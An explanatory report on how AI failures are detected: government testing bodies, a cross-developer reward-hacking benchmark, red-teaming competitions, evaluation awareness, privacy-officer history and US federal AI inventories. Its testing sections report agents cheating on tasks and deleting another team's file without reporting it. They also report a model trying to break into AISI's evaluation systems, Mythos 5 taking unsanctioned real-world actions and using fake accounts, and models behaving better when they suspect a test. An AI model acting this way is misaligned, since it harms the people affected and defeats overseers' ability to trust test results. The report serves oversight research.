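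### Who can demand access and who can act

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the institute's original name, gave it the job of building evidence about advanced AI and supplying technical tools for regulation, but did not make it a regulator. AISI depends on the developer for access to a closed model that is not yet on sale.

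CAISI is in a similar position. It is part of a standards agency and needs developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models, but it can test openly available ones, such as GLM-5.2, without it.

The EU AI Office has more legal power because it is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

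The AI Office's powers under the Act are mainly powers to investigate. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't establish whether it complies, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It does not have to test every model before release. AISI had Zero Energy ready when a new model arrived but could not have forced OpenAI to hand the model over. The AI Office can demand a model, but it still needs suitable tests and people who can run them. Even AISI, which has its own cyber team, brought in an outside firm to help build its range.

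Most of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied also lack the power to act on their results. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study's twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, were in binding law, and none outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Governments that dealt with the models themselves had mostly built capacity to observe them, without placing duties on the companies that make them.

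A body with no legal powers can detect failures as long as developers cooperate. It is weaker when a developer refuses or delays access, or disagrees with a finding. The body can then publish what it has or pass it to a regulator with authority over the developer, if there is one. Deployers can act on a published result without waiting for the developer or a regulator, by choosing another model or restricting what an agent may do.

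### The same tasks for every developer

To make that choice, deployers need results they can compare. Most public data on AI model safety come from the developers' own evaluations, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If two developers use different tasks and scoring rules, one developer's lower failure rate may only mean that its tests were easier.

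On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which puts models from many developers through the same 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which is when an agent gets a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

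| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table shows eight of the 20 models on the benchmark, including the best and the worst. A model's developer is a poor predictor of its result, since the three Google models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Each model was run at least 125 times, so chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, though it could easily explain the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent.

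In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An oversight officer who traced such a loss could not tell whether another model would have left the file alone. With the tracker, the officer could see that some models take shortcuts far more often than others in the same circumstances.

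A company could buy access to all 20 models and compare them itself, but it would first have to invent and check the scenarios. It could not use its logs instead, because if its finance staff use one model and its programmers another, a difference in failure rates may come from the jobs, the models or both.

The tracker's figures depend on the scenarios in it. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1 per cent in the tracker, but on the benchmark that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to judge. A score of 8.0 per cent in the tracker does not mean that a model will cheat in 8 per cent of ordinary tasks. The ranking can help an officer choose a model and decide how closely to watch it, but the officer would have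 to work out the rate from the deployer's own logs.

### Failures that nobody thought to test for

Tests before release cover the failures that testers anticipate, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that real use brings behaviour, attacks and purposes that the testers did not foresee. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that a good result on a fixed benchmark can create a false sense of security, because such benchmarks check for a set list of behaviours and use attacks that do not adapt when the model resists. Zou co-founded Gray Swan, which sells a different kind of test, but the criticism is sound.

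One option is to have many people look for weaknesses. AISI and Gray Swan did this in March and April 2025 with a public competition to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. In a similar competition in November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts, and the success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent against the least. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, which is a good reason not to rely on a small team.

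The organisers of the 2025 competition chose 44 harmful behaviours for participants to try to trigger. Participants could find new ways to trigger them, but had little reason to look for other harmful behaviours. The competition also tested deliberate attacks, while many workplace failures happen without one.

AISI also responds by leaving more of the task open. Its designers planted no route into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The designers still had to decide that hacking was worth testing and build a network for it.

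Some of the most revealing results of central testing come by accident. In its cheating study, AISI describes a cyber test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI had not planned to test for this, and it learned of the attempt as a deployer would, from a security alert on its own systems.

Central testers also have to choose which models to examine. In an account of its first year, AISI said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. That makes sense if the worst dangers come from new abilities. But many organisations use older or cheaper models, which can also make errors such as inventing a football match. A deployer may have to do its own tests if its model isn't advanced enough for a national institute to choose it.

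### Test conditions and working conditions

Tests also simplify the setting. AISI noted that its earlier cyber ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected network, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had stronger controls, but the models still faced no defenders. Because the safeguards were also off, the results probably overstate what an ordinary user could do against a well-defended company through OpenAI's public service. They are more relevant to what might happen if someone got past the safeguards.

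AISI has responded by stating these conditions alongside the results and building harder ranges. It also has a good reason to remove the safeguards. If a safeguard blocks every attempt, the tester learns that it works against those attempts but learns little about the danger if it fails. A deployer needs to know both, so it should also look for a separate test with the safeguards on.

Test conditions can greatly affect how capable a model appears. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra broke into a network with many recommended defences in all 11 completed runs. Both findings can be true, because the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A security manager who read only Irregular's report might feel much safer than one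 who read only AISI's.

Test results also depend on what role people play. The American research organisation RAND had earlier tested whether AI helped people with hacking tasks, and found no statistically significant benefit. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI agents directly with humans, and concluded that AI as of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without expertise. The models had improved between the two studies, but an agent that does the work itself also poses a different risk from a chatbot that advises a beginner, so a deployer that switches from one to the other cannot rely on its earlier tests.

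Realistic tests can be dangerous to run. AISI used to give agents open internet access in its cyber tests so that, as OpenAI explains, they could find their own tools and work more as a real attacker would. In nine of 43 runs in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI then tightened internet access. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) adds that it now monitors tests as they run and has reconsidered how it designs them. These changes make the tests safer, but limiting internet access also makes them less like a real attack.

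AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it made the changes, and resumed most evaluations around the start of October. Deployers that relied on those tests had to wait or find other tests. An officer at one company could have stopped work for two months without affecting other companies.

The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also included plans to study how AI affects the people who use it, and what they use it for at home and at work. Such research could help testers write more realistic tasks, but it would not tell them how a particular employer's staff are currently using AI.

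### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may show in what the model writes or only in its internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Researchers could still judge a model by its test results even if it recognised every test, as long as its behaviour did not change.

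Models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the UK institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic used a narrower measure in its own audit of the model. Its investigators examined the model's internal workings and scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had affected a specific choice. According to cheema, 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models.

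Neither figure measures the size of the effect. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. It is fairly harmless if a model double-checks its work because it suspects a test, but if it cheats less for the same reason, the test results are misleading.

In one small experiment, peralice gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating sharply, from 34 to 7 per cent, but hardly changed that of the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used only one environment for this comparison and called the findings very tentative.

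If suspicion reduced failures by the same proportion in the earlier laboratory example, the chance of detecting a failure in 1,000 designed runs would fall from 99 to about 64 per cent, and the laboratory would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of nearly five.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

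This answer makes a bad test result more credible but cannot restore confidence in a good one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Better training could explain the improvement, but the newer models could also have been more suspicious that they were being tested. Testers could separate these explanations by varying how much a task looks like a test and checking whether the behaviour changes, as peralice did on a small scale.

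An oversight officer has an advantage here because most sessions in a deployer's logs are real work. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its failures are more likely to appear in those logs, provided the deployer keeps them and someone reads them. A model can also mistake real people for part of a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. In a workplace, the first evidence of that mistake might be harm to a customer or colleague.

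## What chief privacy officers show about internal oversight

An oversight officer can find failures in an organisation's logs only if managers let the officer read them, and the findings help only if managers act on them. AI officers are too new to have left much evidence of whether managers do either, but privacy officers have worked in a similar position for more than twenty years. A privacy officer looks for ways an organisation's technology could expose or misuse personal information. The organisation often has reasons to overlook these risks. For example, a border agency wants to identify travellers, and a company wants to know its customers. Managers who buy AI to save time or money have similar reasons to overlook its faults.

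The parallel is imperfect because privacy officers do much of their work before a system is used, by studying its design. A careful reader can tell from a design that a chip will transmit a traveller's name, but nobody could have learned from Copilot's documentation that it would invent a match against West Ham.

### The same chip in two departments

Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), compared how two US government departments handled the same technology. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a computer system that holds personal information. The Office of Management and Budget instructs them to identify the threats, discuss alternatives and explain the final design.

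Both departments wanted to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a device can read without contact, into travel documents. The State Department planned to put chips in US passports to hold the printed details and a digital photograph. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders, as part of a tracking programme called US-VISIT. The DHS chip would hold only a number linked to a database record.

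The main risk was skimming, in which a stranger reads a passport's chip without the holder's knowledge. A skimmer might also track holders or pick out the Americans in a crowd.

By January 2003, State Department staff were discussing skimming, the covert reading of a passport's chip. Yet the department's published assessment, which was meant to record such problems, ran to seven paragraphs and mentioned neither RFID nor any privacy risk. In February 2005 the department proposed a rule without encryption, reasoning that the chip held only what anyone could read on the passport's data page. It ordered tests for skimming the same month, after it had finished the assessment. Following criticism, it added shielding to the cover, an access code and encryption, and the launch slipped by a year. It never considered whether a passport needed a radio chip at all.

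DHS published two assessments, of eight and 33 pages, that described the system and charted threats and countermeasures. Its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the system's design. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, praised the department's work as a model for other security programmes. But Senator Joe Lieberman, who wrote the 2002 Act, complained in December 2003 that DHS had failed to assess the programme's biometric technology.

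Bamberger and Mulligan credit three features of the DHS office. One was Kelly's standing and independence. Congress had created her post by law, the first of its kind in the federal government, and she reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge. The law also required an annual report to Congress. Kelly took this, arguably generously, to mean that neither Ridge nor OMB should edit her report, and she used the prospect of a critical one as leverage inside the department. At State, by contrast, privacy was one of the many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, a post that was vacant for more than a year from 2005.

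Kelly also hired lawyers, technologists and people who knew how government worked. She placed privacy officers in the operating divisions, including one in US-VISIT. Privacy offices elsewhere in government had mostly grown out of units that handled records requests.

Her outside allies included an advisory committee of privacy and security experts from business and universities. It set its own agenda and questioned officials from across the department. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research in which people anticipated objections better when they had to justify themselves to an audience whose views they did not know.

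### What two cases can establish

The same law produced a serious assessment at DHS and a nearly empty one at State. DHS had all three of Kelly's advantages and State had none, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. DHS was also a new department, with fewer settled routines to hinder her work. Bamberger and Mulligan call their lessons tentative.

Details in their paper support the case for Kelly's office more than the case for the advisory committee. OMB let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held information only about foreigners, so DHS did voluntarily what State had to do for American passport holders. DHS announced the committee's first members in February 2005, and both assessments date from 2004, so the committee could have influenced only what came later.

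DHS dropped the RFID plan in February 2007 because the chips could not confirm that the person leaving was the one who had arrived. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy process greatly helped expose this flaw. But congressional auditors had reported the same flaw in January, and trials at five border crossings had found reliability problems, so the plan might have failed even without a privacy officer.

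US-VISIT was also unusual for DHS. According to figures that agencies reported for 2006, the department lacked a proper assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one, compared with 16 per cent across government. These figures should be treated with distrust, because the State Department reported covering 151 per cent of its systems, which is impossible.

Kelly had resigned by then. Her post stayed empty for ten months, until the department appointed a successor with little experience of privacy policy beyond legal notices and records requests. A new secretary, Michael Chertoff, had moved authority to a central policy office. The privacy office lost influence even though the law that created the post was still in force, which suggests that who held the post and whether the secretary supported them mattered at least as much as the job description.

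### Twelve agencies on paper

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how 12 agencies assigned six privacy duties in *Agencies Should Ensure That Designated Senior Officials Have Oversight of Key Functions* (2008). The duties were impact assessments, compliance with the Privacy Act of 1974, policy advice, reporting, complaints and training. One senior official oversaw all six duties at six of the agencies, but at the other six, offices outside the senior official's control handled some of them.

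State and DHS were both among the six with full oversight, and each had put all the duties in one office. Three or four years earlier, they had produced very different assessments of the same technology. Unless State had reorganised in between, a centralised structure is a poor guide to how well an officer performs. GAO did not assess whether any of the structures worked.

GAO found that the senior privacy officials at the Justice and Treasury departments oversaw everything except complaints, which went to the departments' separate bureaus. Both departments disputed this. If GAO was right, several bureaus in a department could have received similar complaints without its privacy official detecting a pattern.

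Five agencies had given the privacy role to their chief information officer, who also runs the agency's technology. These officers know the systems well but have to criticise their own purchases. A chief AI officer whose job includes promoting AI has the same conflict.

GAO also reported that DHS had not yet followed GAO's 2007 advice to appoint privacy officers in its key components. This is hard to reconcile with Kelly's description of officers in every operating division. Perhaps some posts had lapsed, or Kelly and GAO counted different things.

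### Privacy officers in companies

Bamberger and Mulligan also interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States. The officers said a large company needs privacy specialists inside its business units, with named people who are responsible for privacy there and usually report indirectly to the central privacy office. The officers also relied heavily on peers and professional associations because the law gave them few clear standards. A similar network of AI officers could help with scattered failures, because an officer who saw a strange output could ask whether others had seen it.

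*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) added interviews and questionnaires from France, Germany and Spain. American companies had invested heavily in privacy staff although the statutes had not changed, and had come to treat privacy as managing risk and keeping customers' trust. European practice varied greatly between countries. Spanish companies tended to treat data protection as compliance with rules, which made it harder to build into the business. German companies spread expertise through the organisation.

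That difference would matter for AI, because an officer who mainly checks for the right approval form could pass a tool that gives wrong answers every day. But the interviews are weak evidence of how much officers notice, since they depend largely on officers' accounts of their own work.

### What European officers have to work with

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires nearly all public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer. The officer must be independent, have adequate resources and report to the highest level of management. Officers may hold other jobs if the duties do not conflict.

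In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how well organisations were following these rules. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the authorities, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers, and 17,490 completed a questionnaire. Only 2,382 of those were officers, so about 86 per cent of the answers came from the organisations that the officers were supposed to check.

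Officers gave less flattering answers than organisations did:

| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is consulted on every data protection issue | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's advice "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

These are averages of national results. Most authorities questioned either organisations or officers, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. Answers about compliance were also more favourable where authorities ran formal investigations than where they sent anonymous mass surveys. Organisations may have answered more carefully when they knew an investigator would read the reply.

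Resources were much scarcer in government. Authorities that surveyed only private organisations found that 91 per cent of officers had sufficient resources, compared with 66 per cent where authorities surveyed only public bodies. Public-sector officers were also less likely to have a deputy (36 against 56 per cent) or a budget (27 against 57 per cent). Across all sectors, the median national figures were 46 per cent of officers working full time and 34 per cent serving several organisations. An AI officer who worked part time or served several organisations would struggle to read many logs.

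On independence, the median share of respondents who said the officer received instructions on how to do the job was 14 per cent, and the share exceeded 20 per cent in eight countries. At most 4.35 per cent of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalised, but most of the answers came from the employers who might have imposed the penalty. Officers most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year, and an average of 17 per cent of respondents expected no such reports. Reporting once or twice a year might be enough for a policy review, but a faulty AI tool could make thousands of decisions between reports.

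Many officers also had to check their own work. The median share who drafted or carried out impact assessments was 33 per cent, although under the GDPR the organisation must do this and the officer only advises. One authority found law firms that served as a client's data protection officer and also had to defend that client in data protection cases. Up to 15 authorities reported likely conflicts of interest or other risks to independence.

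Despite these figures, ten authorities considered their overall results broadly positive or satisfactory, while four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient.

European officers at least have a regulator behind them. Belgium's authority issued eight decisions on the role between April 2020 and August 2023, covering failures to consult officers, support them or let them report to top management. An American privacy officer who loses an argument may have no comparable regulator to turn to.

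### Where an officer's power comes from

In *Chief privacy officers stuck in the middle* (2006), Gellman argued that federal privacy officers had little power, limited resources and no natural base of support. An agency's lawyers can stop a project by declaring it illegal, but a privacy officer cannot. Some offices might not even let the officer in without an order from the head of the agency.

In Gellman's best example, an agency rejects its privacy officer's advice, and a reporter calls the officer to ask about the decision. The officer will lose the attention of the agency's managers by criticising it, or the trust of Congress and privacy campaigners by defending it. Gellman's advice was to answer only that the agency had duly considered privacy. This may save the officer's career, but nobody outside the agency hears about the problem the officer found.

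Kelly's time at DHS is the best reply to Gellman. She had no veto either, but she had Ridge's support and could warn colleagues about what Congress, the press or the advisory committee would ask. Congress later wrote some of the office's independence into law. By 2008, according to GAO, the DHS privacy officer sent an annual report to Congress without prior comment or amendment by the department's head or OMB. The officer could also conduct investigations and, in some circumstances, issue subpoenas.

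Bamberger and Mulligan also draw on environmental law to argue that outside pressure helps. Since 1969 federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major projects. Many resisted until courts began to halt projects and a White House council issued detailed guidelines. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had challenged a privacy impact assessment in court. An officer can persuade a project's manager much more easily when a judge may stop the project.

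Gellman would have preferred an independent privacy office that could criticise an agency without losing its own budget or influence. Kelly came close to that independence for a while, but her successor's experience fits Gellman's description better. Outside pressure can give an officer power, but the officer keeps that power only if the pressure continues.

A central office inside the administration could apply some of that pressure. Peter Swire was the White House's chief counselor for privacy from 1999 to 2001, a post that George W. Bush's administration did not keep. In *Why the Federal Government Should Have a Privacy Policy Office*, Swire (2011) supported a Commerce Department proposal to create a permanent office.

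Swire's argument rests on a process called clearance. Before an official testifies to Congress, for instance, other agencies read the draft testimony and settle their disagreements. In Swire's experience, a reader from an agency with a very different outlook often challenges assumptions and reduces mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission, the independent regulator that enforces much of US privacy law, can play only a small part in clearance because it has to keep its distance from the administration. Its independence helps it bring cases but excludes it from many policy discussions.

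Critics feared that the Commerce Department would favour the companies that collect data. Swire replied that the new office would add to the Commission's work without replacing it. Commerce could also provide more staff than the White House, where Swire had at most two full-time assistants and one on loan. A White House office, however, could coordinate departments more easily. This is a good case for central advice on privacy policy but a weaker one for central detection, because clearance may catch a mistake in a draft but will not reveal that a working system has started to leak data.

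### Homeland Security in 2025 and 2026

On 21 March 2025, DHS told hundreds of employees in three internal oversight offices that it was dismissing them, according to *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, 2026), a report for two advocacy groups. The offices dealt with civil rights, immigration detention and citizenship services. Kelly's former privacy office was not one of them, but it shared their basic weakness of answering to the department it examined.

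ProPublica reported that the civil rights office lost most of its 150 staff and about 600 investigations stopped. The other two offices had employed about 100 and 40 people, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires nearly all DHS civil rights and civil liberties employees*. In May the department said it would keep the offices open but continue the layoffs. A spokesperson claimed the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement", according to Government Executive's *DHS says it won’t eliminate oversight offices but is still pursuing layoffs* (2025).

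Three advocacy groups sued to restore the staff. A judge refused to halt the cuts in May 2025, dismissed a request for an injunction as moot in July and declined to reconsider in March 2026, according to Democracy Forward, which represents the groups, and the tracking project.

The civil rights office had become less useful even before the layoffs. Staff told ProPublica that they had hesitated to open politically sensitive complaints and had begun to describe their work as keeping the department out of legal trouble. Anyone counting only new cases might have concluded that the department was behaving better.

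DHS also loosened its AI rules. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that since October the department's chief AI officer has been able to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including bans on particular uses.

Governments can cut a central safety body too, but every developer and deployer would probably notice if a national institute stopped publishing tests. A company could give its AI officer a second job without anyone outside finding out.

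### Influence is easier to measure than detection

The main gap in this evidence is that none of these sources counted how many privacy failures officers found or missed. Bamberger and Mulligan judged assessments and design decisions, GAO compared lines of authority, and the European authorities asked about working conditions and influence. In the European survey, an average of 87.5 per cent of respondents said that the officer helped to handle data breaches, but that does not show who first noticed them.

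An AI officer's influence over managers can differ greatly from the officer's ability to detect failures. Managers might consult an officer on every purchase but never show the officer a log, or they might ignore faults that an officer finds every week. In the RFID cases, no privacy officer caught a fault in a system already in use. The closest example was the skimming risk at State, where the problem was already known and the difficulty was getting it into the assessment.

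A better study would take a large set of confirmed breaches, establish who first noticed each one, and compare organisations with full-time, part-time and no privacy officers. It would also need to adjust for how much data each organisation holds. Organisations with more data probably have more breaches and are more likely to employ a full-time officer, so a simple count could make it look as though full-time officers cause breaches.

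Until someone does that work, the privacy evidence is most useful for designing an AI officer's job. The officer should have direct access to the head of the organisation, technical staff in the units that use AI, and enough time for the work. Someone else should buy and promote the tools. The officer should be able to send findings to a regulator or other outside body without a manager editing them first. These conditions would help an officer get a known fault fixed. To find faults, the officer would also need the system's logs, complaints from everyone it affects, and a complete list of the AI tools in use.

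## What US federal AI inventories reveal

US federal agencies must keep a list of the AI they use, called an AI use case inventory. In December 2020, President Trump ordered them to publish these inventories, and Congress made this a legal requirement two years later. Each entry describes one use of AI, such as a model that helps choose tax returns for audit. Each agency's chief AI officer maintains its inventory, which is updated at least once a year, and OMB, the White House's budget office, combines the inventories into one public file. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses.

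### An officer who promotes AI and checks it

The present system began in March 2024 with OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memo gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who had to advocate for AI inside the agency and in public, remove barriers to its use, and manage its risks. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), under which the officer must still both promote AI adoption and oversee the agency's compliance with AI rules. An agency can give the post to its chief information officer, who may have bought the systems that the post oversees. The experience of privacy officers suggests that the officer overseeing AI should not also buy or promote it.

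Both memos require extra safeguards for riskier uses. Both let an officer waive a safeguard for a particular system only after finding in writing that applying it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An officer who has spent a year persuading managers to adopt a tool is poorly placed to judge whether testing it would be such an impediment.

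The 2025 memo lists seven safeguards, which it calls minimum risk management practices. Agencies must test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. If a use does not comply, the agency must stop it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them.

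These rules apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. These include decisions that significantly affect people's access to benefits, jobs or housing. A use can qualify as high-impact even if a person reviews every output.

### What changed in 2025

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* presents the new guidance as similar to the old. The new guidance keeps chief AI officers, inventories, waivers and many of the safeguards. But several of the smaller changes affect how likely an agency is to notice a failure and how much OMB learns about it.

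| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Label for riskier uses | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Checks on a system in use | Human review and new real-world tests at least once a year | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible |
| Notice to people whom an AI-based decision harms | Required for rights-impacting uses, with some exceptions | Not among the seven safeguards |
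| Who can decide that a presumed risky use is not risky | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer |
| What OMB learns of that decision | A report with evidence within 30 days | The decision, on request |

The yearly retest is probably the biggest loss. A system that worked when the agency bought it can get worse as its data or users change, and a fixed retest date would force someone to check. The 2025 memo still requires monitoring that can detect such changes, but "where feasible" gives a busy office a reason to put it off. Notifying people matters too, because someone who does not know that AI contributed to their being refused benefits has no reason to report an AI failure.

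The last row of the table is less certain than the others. The main text of the 2025 memo requires officers to give OMB these decisions on request, but a summary of actions at the end lists the decisions among the items agencies must report directly.

Critics also object to the phrase "principal basis". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) treats it as a narrower test that the Trump administration introduced, though OMB had already told agencies in 2024 to apply it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. Whether AI plays any part in the decision would be easier to determine. A program that sorts benefit claims into fast and slow piles leaves each final decision to a person, but it still affects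 how long claimants wait and how closely staff examine their claims.

### Counting the uses

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105 per cent since 2024, while Brookings reports 69 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but GovExec starts from 1,757 uses in 2024 and Brookings from the 2,133 in OMB's combined file for that year. GovExec does not explain where its lower figure comes from. It also counts 56 participating agencies in 2025, while Brookings counts 41.

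Neither percentage is a good measure of how much the government's AI use grew. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman said this reflected changes in reporting rather than a major change in actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA had started to include research and development projects. Its 407 additional entries account for more than a quarter of the government's increase over the 2,133 figure.

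Many of the entries are also not in everyday use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 entries. The rest include planned and retired systems.

The high-impact label is unevenly spread across agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses of any agency, 447, but labelled very few of them high-impact. Differences in their work may explain some of this, since a hospital uses AI on patients and a research office may not. Officers may also label the same system differently, as two offices did in at least one case.

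PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared three years of entries and found that two Justice Department offices classified the tool differently. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

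### Blank safeguards

Agencies must state in the inventory whether they have carried out the safeguards for each high-impact use in operation. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85 per cent of these uses lacked some of the required information.

Veterans Affairs accounts for a large part of that figure. Counts from Das and colleagues imply about 227 deployed high-impact uses across the government, of which 102 had no answer to the question about potential impacts. Veterans Affairs left 94 of those answers blank. If Brookings worked from the same entries, about three-quarters of the deployed high-impact uses at other agencies still lacked something. The problem was therefore widespread, but one department's decision about what to publish could change the national figure substantially.

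A blank does not prove that nobody tested the system. Friedler said that Veterans Affairs might be taking as much care as before and publishing less about it, though the missing detail made her less confident. The 2024 entry for one of the department's tools, the Care Assessment Needs Score, described the medical and social data the tool used and named race, sex and age among its inputs. The 2025 entry left those questions blank, and nothing in it suggests that the tool had changed. Das and colleagues compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript page scraped clean and written over.

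A fully completed entry can also be nearly useless. In many entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards with the same statement, that the person responsible had relied on the department's AI governance practices. Homeland Security was already using a tool to screen job applicants when it wrote that a later assessment would identify the potential impacts. Agencies reported that they had established training for operators in only 18.1 per cent of the entries for deployed high-impact systems, although operators are often best placed to notice a wrong output.

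### Uses that lost the label

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, by agency and name, to see whether agencies had changed their views of risk. It found that 175 uses labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 were labeled high-impact in 2025, 32 lost their risk label, and eight gained one for the first time. The 32 that lost their label included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which sort threats for FBI field offices or support investigations.

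Das and colleagues used looser matching rules, checked uncertain pairs by hand, and linked 1,332 uses. Of the 272 that had a risk label in 2024, 228 were later labeled high-impact. Both studies therefore found a rate of about five in six, which is reassuring given how different their totals are.

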